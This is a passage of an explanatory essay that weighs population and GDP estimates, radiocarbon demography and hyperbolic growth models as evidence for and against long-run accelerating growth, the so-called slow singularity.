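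Even these two closely related series disagree. *The lost millennium* points out that world population hardly grows between 200 and 500 CE in McEvedy and Jones, whereas HYDE shows no such stall. Three centuries of near-stagnation would matter to anyone asking whether growth sped up during the farming era, but we don't know whether they happened.

### What happens if the figure for year 1 is wrong

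The case for acceleration before 1500 depends heavily on a single number. Kremer's table gives a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. Population therefore doubled about 5.4 times in the first 10,000 years, or once every 1,850 years. Over the next 1,500 years it doubled 1.3 times, or once every 1,135 years, which looks like a clear acceleration.

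But a comparison of published estimates by the U.S. Census Bureau has figures for the year 1 ranging from 170 million to 400 million, and the one from McEvedy and Jones is the lowest. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben put it at 255 million. If he was right and the other two numbers stay the same, the doubling time rises from about 1,670 years to about 2,035, and the acceleration disappears:

| Population in year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
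|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,135 years |
| 200 million | 1,770 years | 1,380 years |
| 231 million | 1,710 years | 1,710 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,035 years |
| 300 million | 1,605 years | 2,985 years |

The break-even figure is about 231 million, so an error of a little over a third would remove the acceleration. McEvedy and Jones themselves thought estimates for early periods were usually accurate to within an order of magnitude.

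Biraben also estimated a higher population for 1500 (460 million), so using only one of his figures may be unfair. With both, the later doubling time is about 1,760 years, still slightly longer than the earlier one.

Mistakes about the population in 10,000 BCE matter much less. The Census Bureau's range for that date is 1 to 10 million. With 170 million people in the year 1, that range gives an earlier doubling time of between about 1,350 and 2,450 years, which is always longer than the later doubling time of 1,135 years. An error in the starting population has less effect because it is spread over 10,000 years of growth. After the year 1, population grew only two and a half times in fifteen centuries, so a 1.5-fold error is a large part of that growth.

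### What poor data can still show

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented at length on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepted most of this. He agreed that a 1.5-fold error in the figure for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration, and thought the real error could easily be larger. But he argued that even very rough figures rule out some histories, because steady growth compounds to absurd totals over thousands of years.

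The world's population must have grown more slowly before the year 1 than after it. Suppose it grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had been growing at the same rate since 10,000 BCE. It would then have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. If there were 170 million people in the year 1, there would have been only about 13,000 in 10,000 BCE, and nobody's estimate is anywhere near that low.

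Christiano recognised that this argument is weaker with other plausible inputs. If there were two separate revolutions, agricultural and industrial, he thinks the second must have begun by 1500, so a fair comparison should stop there. If population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 2^(10,000/1,500), or about 100-fold growth before the year 1. The starting population would then be about 2 million, which is quite possible.

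Kremer's population figures also rise only about 3.6-fold between the year 1 and 1700, not fivefold. At a steady rate, that implies roughly 1,800-fold growth before the year 1 and a starting population of about 90,000, which is still far too few. But if the population in the year 1 was 255 million, as Biraben estimates, the starting population is about 1.5 million, which is within the Census Bureau's range. Christiano's calculation therefore rules out steady growth only if the low figure for the year 1 is correct.

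Population grew much more slowly in the farming era than in modern times, and no plausible error in the totals would change that. A population of 4 million growing at 1 percent a year would pass a billion in less than 600 years, so growth at anything like the modern rate can't have lasted long. But we can't tell from the totals whether the rate rose gradually between the first farms and 1500 or stayed much the same.

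Garfinkel and Christiano drew different conclusions from this. Christiano thought losing the year-1 figure removed one data point in favour of continuous acceleration, but he estimated that data from 10,000 BCE to 1500 make up only about a sixth of the evidence. He gave much more weight to the speed-up after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel replied that growth after 1500 doesn't help choose between a long trend and a transition lasting a few centuries, since it would be fast either way. He also thought Christiano trusted the later figures too much, which are still guesses for most of the world until at least 1800. By his recollection, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent as late as the 1970s.

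They also disagreed about method. Christiano wanted to compare a few widely spaced dates, because an error in the data distorts the estimated growth rate less over a long interval. Garfinkel preferred to fit a curve that allows for noise and test whether exponential growth can be rejected, since one unusually fast millennium might be due to chance. He added that with data this bad the choice of method hardly matters. Radiocarbon dates are an alternative to the *Atlas*, but neither was sure how far to trust them.

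### From population to output

The output series also require estimates of income per person. Angus Maddison estimated this for the world from 1820 onwards, and Brad De Long (1998) extended the estimates backwards in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. De Long assumed that the same linear relationship held in earlier times. It gives an income of about $340 at zero population growth. In Kremer's table, population grows by 0.056 percent a year after the year 1, which adds about $65 and brings the total close to De Long's figure of $404 for that year.

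De Long presented this way of inferring income from population growth as something to accept only "if you are enough of a Malthusian", and the correlation behind it comes from a period in which both were rising anyway. The method also turns any halt in population growth into a fall in income, even when a disaster caused the halt. De Long's estimates of world income per person fall by a third between 1000 and 1300 because population growth stops in a century for which Kremer's table notes the Mongol invasions. In Kremer's own model, such deaths leave more land for each survivor and so make the survivors richer.

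A bigger problem for the thesis is that any error in the population figures enters De Long's output series twice, because he multiplies the number of people by an income per person that he estimates from the same figures. His world output rises 5.4-fold between the years 1 and 1700, close to Christiano's fivefold, while population rises 3.6-fold. Output grows faster than population entirely because of his income formula, so the output series is not independent evidence of acceleration.

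De Long also reported a version based on Maddison's preferred alternative, in which income per person is constant until 1500, then grows by 0.2 percent a year in Western Europe, 0.1 percent in Eastern Europe and Latin America, and not at all in Asia and Africa until 1820. Output before 1500 therefore grows at the same rate as population. Maddison's population figures for that period come largely from McEvedy and Jones, although he revised 23 percent of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500. According to Guinnane, Maddison chose their African figures over earlier ones because they "assumed a more dynamic growth process", that is, because he agreed with the economic account behind them.

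Some physical evidence suggests that early incomes were low. In Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), a reprint with new passages, De Long remarked that without data "we can make data up out of thin air", and then checked his inference against skeletons. Men in preindustrial farming societies were about 63 inches (160 cm) tall on average, compared with 69 inches (175 cm) both today and before farming. He found no consistent trend in heights between the invention of agriculture and industrialisation. Disease as well as hunger stunts growth, but heights are at least measured, and they support multiplying population by a roughly constant income, though they don't show whether the population figures are right.

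### Can one number cover 12,000 years of changing goods?

Maddison's method values past production at recent prices, and De Long thought this missed most of what had changed. He estimated that about three-quarters of the world's spending goes on kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. In his preferred series, he therefore multiplied income growth since 1800 by roughly four, a figure he called somewhat arbitrary. This adjustment raises the growth in world output between 1800 and 2000 from 59-fold to 234-fold.

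De Long made no such adjustment for earlier inventions, such as wheels, glass or paper. His preferred series has a sharper break at the Industrial Revolution than the unadjusted one purely because of where he applied the multiplier. Hanson used the preferred series for his growth modes, while Newberry favoured the unadjusted one.

In August 2026, the economist Philip Trammell argued that the problem is more fundamental than choosing the right multiplier. Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. This average is reliable if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income. But poor people spend a much larger share of their income on food than rich people do, and when spending shares change with income, measured growth depends on the order in which goods become plentiful.

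Suppose an economy produces only food and cloth, and people spend 80 percent of their income on food. That share falls steadily to 50 percent as food doubles, and doubling cloth doesn't affect it. Measured output rises about 2.2-fold if food doubles first and then cloth, but only about 1.8-fold if cloth doubles first, even though people end up with the same amounts of both.

New goods cause a similar problem. Trammell gives the example of an economy that produces only food until people invent string quartets. The quartets make people better off, but if their supply then grows more slowly than average, this lowers measured growth.

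Trammell grants that GDP tracks prosperity within a single region's history, over long periods as well as short ones. He objects to using it to compare different possible futures, so his argument gives no reason to doubt that the world is much richer than it was in 1700. But fitting a hyperbola takes more than knowing which year was richer, because the growth exponent B depends on how many times larger output became. That multiple could have been different if the same inventions had arrived in a different order.

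The problem is worst around 1800. Before then, world output is close to population multiplied by a subsistence income, and afterwards it is increasingly an index of a changing set of goods. The continuity claim depends on both parts of the series measuring the same thing. Population figures avoid this problem because a person in 10,000 BCE counts the same as a person today. But population growth has been slowing since 1968, so anyone who thinks the acceleration will resume has to argue from output.

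## Evidence from prehistoric and isolated peoples

If the slow-singularity thesis is right, growth began to accelerate when people began to farm. Estimates of world population seem to fit this. From his table, Kremer calculated that population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. The growth rate rose about fiftyfold around the time farming began, and then only doubled before 1600. But the early totals are guesses, so they can't show whether farming caused the jump. Archaeologists have looked for better evidence in what prehistoric people left behind.

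### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of a bone or a piece of charcoal from how much is left. More people leave more hearths, bones and nutshells. Archaeologists therefore use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough measure of a region's population.

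Because the amount of radioactive carbon in the air has varied, archaeologists use a calibration curve to convert each radiocarbon measurement into probabilities for different calendar years. They then add up the probabilities for each year across thousands of remains. If the total for 5000 BCE is twice the total for 6700 BCE, they infer that the population doubled in between. They can't tell from this how many people there were, but they need only the ratio to calculate a growth rate.

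The method assumes that people produce datable material in proportion to their numbers, and that a constant share of it survives, is excavated and is dated (Contreras and Meadows 2014). But older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, so a smaller share of them survives, which makes population growth look faster than it was. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, corrected for this with a formula in which the number of surviving remains is proportional to (age + 2,176)^(−1.39). Under this formula, material from 6,000 years ago is about 2.4 times as likely to survive as material from 13,000 years ago. Over that period, the correction lowers the estimated growth rate by about 0.012 percentage points a year, a large change for a rate of about 0.04 percent.

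Archaeologists also date some sites much more thoroughly than others. To deal with this, *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) groups the dates from each site into phases of at most 200 years and counts each phase once. Other problems are harder to remove. Irregularities in the calibration curve produce false peaks, and Zahid and colleagues suspect two in their own data, at around 9,500 and 12,700 years ago. Carleton points out that the height of the summed curve reflects both the number of events and the uncertainty of their dates. *Statistical Inference of Prehistoric Demography from Frequency Distributions of Radiocarbon Dates* (Crema, 2022) reviews many proposed remedies and concludes that many of these problems have no ready-made solution.

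The most serious problem for the slow-singularity thesis is that farmers live differently from foragers. A farming village and a foragers' camp may each count as one site phase, though more people lived in the village. From ethnographic records and the areas of excavated settlements, Downey and colleagues estimated that a farming settlement represents two to eight times as many people as a forager one. People who took up farming also changed how they lived and what they made, and in his comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Paul Christiano said he didn't expect to trust radiocarbon dates for tracking changes in growth among people going through such changes.

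### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

The 7,900 dates that Zahid and colleagues analysed came from Wyoming and Colorado, where people foraged throughout the period studied. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by 0.041 percent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Estimates for North America as a whole, for Australia and for Europe as it took up farming were all close to this. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and that something affecting all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, had kept it near 0.04 percent. Bettinger (2016) agreed in a commentary, *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, that the foragers' long-term growth was comparable to that of farmers.

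If they are right, population growth didn't accelerate for most of the farming era. A population growing by 0.04 percent a year from 10,000 BCE would have reached a billion in 1800 if it had started with about 9 million people, which is within the U.S. Census Bureau's range for that date. But growth can't have been that fast throughout human history. Zahid and colleagues calculate that the same rate, projected backwards from 1800, leaves only a few people alive about 50,000 years ago, and modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Growth must therefore have sped up at some point, but the cause may have been the end of the ice age rather than the start of farming.

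The agreement between regions is less impressive than it looks. Zahid and colleagues checked their result against a world series that doesn't use radiocarbon dates, which also gave 0.04 percent. But that series comes from HYDE, so its early figures rest partly on growth rates that McEvedy and Jones assumed.

The European figure may also be too low, because it doesn't allow for larger settlements. If each date from a farming site represents four times as many people as one from a forager site, growth over 6,000 years would be about 0.06 percent a year instead of 0.04.

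The choice of period matters too. The Wyoming and Colorado curve levels off about 6,000 years ago and then declines. Average growth there from 13,000 to 3,000 years ago would be below 0.03 percent a year. People had not been in the Americas for long 13,000 years ago, so some of the early growth may have come from filling empty land. That can't explain the growth in Australia, though, where people had lived for tens of thousands of years and population grew by about 0.04 percent a year over the last 5,000 years.

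### The Neolithic demographic transition

Evidence from cemeteries suggests that farming did affect population growth. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the last, so a larger share of the dead are young. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel therefore measured the share of skeletons aged 5 to 19 among those aged 5 or over, leaving out younger children because cemeteries often contain too few of them. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, his comparison of 200 cemeteries suggests that fertility rose fairly abruptly across the northern hemisphere after people took up farming. He estimated that it rose from 4.5 to 10 births per woman in the Levant. Archaeologists call this rise in fertility, and the surge in population they think it caused, the Neolithic demographic transition.

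Downey and colleagues tested the idea with skeletons and radiocarbon dates from Europe. In 101 cemeteries, the median share of young skeletons rose from 16 percent before farming to 27 percent after. They also compared 8,023 dates from 24 regions, counting years from the local arrival of farming. Forager sites increased by about 0.012 percent a year before farming arrived, while farming sites increased by about 0.092 percent a year, more than seven times as fast. But within centuries, the boom was generally followed by a collapse.

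The sevenfold difference overstates how much farming increased population growth. Downey and colleagues counted forager and farming sites separately, and the number of forager sites fell steeply after farming arrived. Each region began with almost no farming sites, and many of the first farmers were immigrants. The farmers' rapid growth therefore reflects immigration and the replacement of foragers, as well as a real increase in population.

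Still, booms followed by busts appear in many places. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (Porčić, Blagojević and Stefanović, 2016) found population growth in present-day Serbia after about 6200 BCE, when farming arrived, and a bust by about 5400 BCE. In the central Mediterranean, *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* dates the rise to about 8,100 years ago and the peak to 600 years later. Forest regrowth shows that at least some later declines were real. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports that pollen there shows trees returning between 2900 and 2500 BCE, presumably because people had abandoned fields and pastures, and that forests regrew similarly in Sweden and Denmark a little earlier.

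Researchers disagree about why populations collapsed. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* links European booms and busts to the sun and the climate, but earlier work that Downey and colleagues cite found no correlation with past climate. Exhausted soil and disease are other possible causes.

A population surge after farming is compatible with an unchanged long-run growth rate. A population that triples in 700 years grows by 0.16 percent a year, but averaged over 6,000 years, the tripling adds less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth. Higher fertility needn't mean lasting growth, because deaths may also rise. On Zahid and colleagues' estimates, a forager population needs 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04 percent a year, and 4.15 births would double that rate. A fertility increase as large as the one Bocquet-Appel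 estimated for the Levant would have caused explosive growth if death rates had stayed the same. Settled people living close together probably had more children but also died more often from infections.

Farming may therefore have raised how many people the land could support without permanently raising the growth rate. But in Kremer's model, the larger population should then have improved technology faster and so grown faster. The European record fits this prediction poorly over the first few millennia of farming, although the large booms and busts could hide a slow rise in the average growth rate.

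### Did farming cause the surges?

In eastern North America, population grew rapidly before people domesticated plants. *Archaeology*'s "Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication" (2016) describes an analysis by Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel of more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates. The population nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, but people did not domesticate plants until about 5,000 years ago. This fits an old theory by the archaeologist Lewis Binford that population growth pushed foragers into producing food.

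Downey and colleagues say that the cemetery evidence helped refute Binford's theory, because the share of young skeletons rose after farming began, not before. But farming came to Europe from southwest Asia, so European cemeteries can't show why people elsewhere invented it. People in eastern North America domesticated plants independently, so the region is a better test, provided the dates track population size.

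*Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds that the main increase in population in central Europe and southern Scandinavia came in the late fourth and early third millennia BCE, long after the first crops, and connects it with wheels, wagons and ploughs. It also dates the decline in southeastern Europe much later than Bocquet-Appel did.

With so many possible causes, it's easy to find one for any surge after the fact. A surge that starts with the first crops can be taken as evidence for farming, and one that starts two thousand years later as evidence for intensive farming. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano objected that the supposedly pivotal events differed from one population series to another, and proposed analysing the curves without reference to those events. He had simulated growth that accelerated smoothly but with random fluctuations,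 and found that two unrelated exponential curves joined together often fitted the results well, even though the underlying process had no break.

Downey and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem, because they set year zero for each region from archaeological evidence of farming, not from the population curve. Their result is therefore better evidence that farming caused a surge than a list of surges with a different explanation for each. But it covers only regions that got farming from elsewhere, and it can't show that ploughs, irrigation or any later change in farming permanently raised growth. If Christiano is right that a smoothly accelerating process with enough noise can produce almost any regional curve, these curves are also weak evidence for the smooth acceleration he favours.

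### Why growth was so slow before farming

According to *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, one estimate puts growth before the end of the last ice age at 0.001 to 0.003 percent a year, so that population took at least 23,000 years to double. But foragers can have many children. Anthropologists have observed forager populations growing by 1 to 3 percent a year, and at 1 percent, a hundred people would become billions in less than 2,000 years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, collected estimates of both kinds, some of which are in this table:

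| Foragers | Measured over | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming and Colorado | 7,000 years | 0.04 |
| Australia | 5,000 years | 0.04 |
| Kuril Islands, north of Japan | 500 years | 0.2 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 40 years | 2.0 |
| Asmat, New Guinea | 17 years | 1.5 |
| Agta, Philippines | 15 years | 1.4 |

The first three estimates come from radiocarbon dates and the others from counts of living people. The rates are much higher over short periods, as they would be if forager populations repeatedly boomed and crashed. Tax records for the Sámi of northern Scandinavia, many of whom still lived by hunting and gathering in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, show growth of 1 to 3 percent a year interrupted by sudden falls. War caused one fall. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth, and people at the time complained of hunger and a shortage of game.

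To test whether archaeologists could detect such cycles, Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, and drew 5,000 imaginary radiocarbon dates from it. The summed dates recovered changes in the long-run average but missed almost all the booms and crashes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen therefore think that long-run growth rates measure changes in how much food the environment provides, and may reveal little about births and deaths. This casts doubt on Zahid and colleagues' figure of 4.11 births per woman, but not on the growth rate they calculated it from.

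On this view, foragers' numbers stayed low because the supply of wild plants and animals limited them. Their populations could grow in the long run only if the environment became richer, and they shrank if it became poorer. *Widespread population decline in South America correlates with mid-Holocene climate change*, for example, finds downturns beginning about 8,600 years ago, as the climate became more variable. People may also have limited their own numbers, for instance by infanticide, but it is hard to explain why a limit set by custom would hold for so long in so many societies.

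Kremer's explanation is that there were too few people to invent better tools, whereas Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that foragers can't keep growing in number unless the environment becomes more productive. The Wyoming and Colorado result is hard to reconcile with their argument. Growth of 0.041 percent a year for 7,000 years multiplies a population by about 18, and the wild food supply seems unlikely to have increased as much. Better hunting and food processing, or the settlement of empty land, could explain the rest of the growth.

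### Why several peoples invented farming after the ice age

Modern humans lived as foragers for most of their 200,000-year history. Then, within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, people in southwest Asia, China, Mexico and other places separately began to grow crops. They started close enough together in time that there was probably a common cause.

The obvious candidate is climate. The Holocene, which began about 12,000 years ago and continues today, brought higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and a more stable climate. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming had been impossible during the ice age because the climate could change sharply within a lifetime and low carbon dioxide slowed plant growth. They also thought that competition between groups would make farming almost inevitable in the long run once the climate allowed it,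 since farmers can feed more people from the same land.

A warmer climate alone probably doesn't explain why farming began. The climate was also warm about 125,000 years ago, and as far as anyone knows nobody farmed then. People may have known too little about plants to farm, or been too few to need to. A defender of the slow-singularity thesis could say that foragers everywhere had been building up knowledge, so several peoples were ready to farm when the climate improved again.

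Kremer's model doesn't explain the timing so well. The Old World had more than twice as much land as the Americas, so at equal population densities its technology should have improved more than twice as fast after the two lost contact. Yet the oldest known crop in the Americas, squash from southern Mexico, is about 10,000 years old, only a thousand years or so younger than the first crops of southwest Asia. A change in climate that affected both regions explains this better. That is a problem for the single-process claim, because it means something outside the feedback loop between people and ideas triggered the largest jump in growth before industrialisation. The loop could still have sped up growth afterwards.

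### Kremer's isolated land masses

As the ice melted, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer treated this as a natural experiment. If people in each place started with similar technology and at a similar density, the larger land masses had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Boserup's theory predicts no such difference.

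| Land mass | Area, million km² | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | Most advanced of the five |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Foraging, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Foraging, without those tools |
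| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0 | No inhabitants left |

The area of Flinders Island comes from Kremer's text; the figure in his table is ten times larger. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer ranked the five places by technology and found the same order as for land area. He calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited places, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

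The ranking by density is less clear, because Australia's estimated density falls within the range estimated for Tasmania. Kremer replies that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. Population estimates for the Americas also vary widely, and his is at the low end, but this hardly affects the ranking, because the Americas would have needed about 186 million people to match the Old World's density.

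Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He assumed that all the regions began at 0.031 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BCE, and chose the rate of invention that would bring the Old World to 4.85 by 1500. The model gives 0.056 for the Americas, 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania. It correctly predicts a huge gap between the Old World and Australia and almost none between Australia and Tasmania, because hyperbolic growth magnifies differences between large populations but barely changes those between small ones. But the prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated density.

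The calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. With the rate of invention that Kremer chose, the Old World's population would become infinite in the 1570s. If isolation had begun a century earlier, the population would have become infinite before 1500. Kremer acknowledged that his assumptions were "heroic", and showed that other reasonable assumptions raise the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The main result is therefore the order of the regions.

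The order is good evidence that land area mattered, but a large land mass has advantages besides more inventors. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counted 14 large mammals that people domesticated before modern times, of which 13 came from Eurasia, one from South America and none from Australia. Animals that could pull ploughs would have raised population density even if inventors had been equally rare everywhere. A larger area also offers more wild plants to domesticate. The 1 in 24 figure is the chance of getting this order by luck, so it doesn't help decide between these explanations.

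Kremer adds two more islands, Britain and Japan, but they are weaker evidence. Britain fell behind mainland Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BCE, and immigrants later brought farming and metalworking. Kremer, relying on an encyclopedia, says Japan also had very primitive technology until immigrants arrived from mainland Asia. But foragers in Japan made some of the oldest pottery in the world, which doesn't fit that description.

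### Tasmania and the complexity of tools

Tasmania is the most interesting of the five cases because its people lost technology. Archaeological evidence shows that they once made bone tools and later stopped. Kremer's simple model can't produce this loss because technology only accumulates in it. He noted that letting technology decay would allow a small population to stagnate or die out, but he thought this mattered little for the world as a whole.

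In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a way for it to happen. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, by luck or insight, do better. In a larger group, someone is more likely to do better, and everyone in the next generation can copy that person. The average skill changes each generation by

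−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people learning from one another, α is how much an average copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. Below some critical population, skill declines. If α is nine times β, the critical population is about 4,500. If a skill is a little harder to copy, so that α is ten times β, the critical population is about 12,400. Isolated Tasmanians could therefore have kept simple tools while losing complicated ones.

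In 2016, the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued that such models link population to technology only under implausible conditions. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and if nobody seeks out the best toolmaker, a larger population gives little or no advantage. They also thought the evidence contradicted the models, because the complexity of foragers' tools seems to depend more on the environment, for example how risky it is to come home without food, than on the number of people. Other critics have suggested that Tasmanians gave up some tools because they no longer needed them.

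Henrich and several colleagues (2016) replied, citing among other evidence an experiment by Maxime Derex and others in which groups of 2 to 16 people learned to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets. The larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated design. The reply also cited research on how often foragers meet people from other bands. This is relevant because N in the model is the number of people who can learn from one another. That number may be much larger than a band or much smaller than a region's population, so a test that uses the wrong number could miss a real effect.

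Outside the laboratory, the best evidence for an effect of population comes from farming and fishing societies. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of tools, and more complex ones, where there were more people. Malekula, with about 1,100 people in their data, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. An effect of population is therefore plausible, but on these figures it is much weaker than proportional, since Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five or six times as many kinds of tools.

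This matters for the slow-singularity thesis because Henrich's model and Kremer's imply different kinds of acceleration. Doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves in Kremer's model, but only adds a fixed amount to the rate of improvement in Henrich's. If Henrich's measure of skill is read as the logarithm of technology, and population grows in step with technology, a population above the critical size grows faster and faster but does not become infinite in finite time.

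## Fitting one accelerating curve to the whole record

Several researchers have tested whether long-run figures for population or output follow a curve like Kremer's, which becomes infinite at a definite date. They all had to use rough estimates for early periods, and no fitting method can correct the errors in them.

### Von Foerster's equation

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the first well-known fit in *Science* in 1960. They began by noticing that exponential growth doesn't require people to have anything to do with one another. If two villages each grow by 1 percent a year, the two together also grow by 1 percent, even if the villagers never meet. But real people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, so the growth rate should depend on how many of them there are. This led the three researchers to the hyperbolic equation, and they fitted its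 solution to about 2,000 years of population estimates:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026 written as a decimal. The power, 0.99, equals 1/B, so B is about 1.01, almost exactly what Kremer's simple model predicts. The formula makes population almost inversely proportional to the number of years left before that date, so population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The growth rate in any year is 99 percent divided by the number of years left.

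| Year | Formula | Estimated or actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1800 | 833 million | 900 million |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.08 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

From 1800 to 1960, the formula is within 10 percent of the estimates. It does much worse for the year 1, giving a figure below the Census Bureau's range, and it fails after 2000. It gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026, but about 8.3 billion were alive that October, a month before the supposed doomsday.

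The failure took a long time to show up in the totals. World population was larger than the formula predicted until the early 1990s, so someone checking in 1990 might have thought the forecast slightly too low. By then, population growth had been slowing for more than twenty years. The formula implied growth of about 2.9 percent a year by 1993, and the actual rate was about half that. Growth rates are a more sensitive test than totals, because a total reflects all earlier growth and can stay close to a curve long after the growth rate has departed from it.

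### Kremer's regressions

Kremer tested growth rates directly. He divided the time from one million BCE to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the average growth rate in each with the population at its start. If technology improved at a pace unrelated to population, the two should show no relationship. If his simple model was right, they should fall on a straight line through zero. The best-fitting line was

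growth rate in percent a year = −0.002 + 0.524 × population in billions

On this fit, a world population of one billion would grow by about 0.5 percent a year, and one of three billion by about 1.6 percent. The slope has a standard error of 0.026, which puts it about 20 standard errors above zero, and the intercept is too small to distinguish from zero.

| Version of the regression | Slope | Standard error | Variation explained |
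|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 periods | 0.524 | 0.026 | 92% |
| Since 200 BCE | 0.537 | 0.033 | 91% |
| All periods, long ones weighted more | 0.504 | 0.037 | 62% |
| Since 200 BCE, long ones weighted more | 0.548 | 0.038 | 79% |
| Eleven periods of about 200 years | 1.11 | 0.155 | 85% |

The weighted versions account for average growth being less erratic over a millennium than over a decade. The slope in the last row is higher because growth speeds up during a long period, so the average is well above the rate at the start. Kremer also got positive slopes with three other sets of world population estimates, and for Europe, China and India separately.

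He argued that random errors in the data would make the relationship between population and growth look weaker than it was. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to go with fast growth. This is a good reply to complaints about noise, but it works less well for figures that McEvedy and Jones produced with a rule, because those errors aren't random.

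Two series that both rise over time can seem related when they aren't, so Kremer checked whether the gaps between the line and the data tended to close again. They did, though the test statistic of −4.25 only just passed the strictest threshold, −4.23. He also looked for a break at 1800. He found none in the full sample, but he did find one when he ended the sample in 1960, before population growth started to slow. He thought research might have become more productive around 1800.

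A positive slope isn't enough to show continuous acceleration. A single jump in growth at the Industrial Revolution would also produce a positive slope, because the world after 1800 had both more people and faster growth. Kremer therefore repeated the regression on samples that ended earlier. In the unweighted version, the relationship was statistically significant by 4000 BCE and remained so until the Roman Empire began to decline in the second century. It was significant again in 1000 and 1100, lost significance with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regained it after 1500, except during the disasters of 1600–1650. When longer periods were given more weight, the relationship was significant at every date after 4000 BCE.

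By 4000 BCE there are only six data points, mostly guesses about foragers followed by the jump at the start of farming. A relationship that begins with that jump doesn't show that growth then sped up among farmers, so this is weaker support for acceleration before industry than it looks.

The line also fits the early farming era badly. For 3000 BCE, when the table gives a population of 14 million, the line predicts growth of less than 0.01 percent a year, but Kremer's figure is 0.066 percent. For 1000 BCE, his figure is 0.139 percent, nearly six times the prediction. These misses hardly affect the unweighted regression, because errors of around 0.1 percentage points are tiny beside the 2 percent growth of the 1960s. Kremer used the same fact to defend the early data, since even large proportional errors in such small growth rates are small in absolute terms. But because the early errors count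 for so little, the 92 percent comes mostly from the last two centuries.

Early growth was faster than the line, which suggests a B below 1. Between 3000 BCE and 1960, population in the table rose 216-fold and its growth rate rose about 31-fold, which corresponds to a B of about 0.64. When Kremer estimated B by regression, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on the weighting and on whether he included the years after 1960. He advised taking these estimates "with a grain of salt".

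He also conceded that a variable that grows exponentially with time can, at some growth rates, explain the data well enough to make population unnecessary. He preferred population because few obvious economic variables had grown exponentially, and because he had a theory to explain population's role. That preference is reasonable, but it is based on the theory rather than the regression.

### Johansen and Sornette

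In 2001 the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves to both population and world output, and got about the same critical date from each: 2052, give or take ten years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Roodman notes that the two series were bound to have similar shapes because the output data came from De Long, who had inferred early incomes from population growth.

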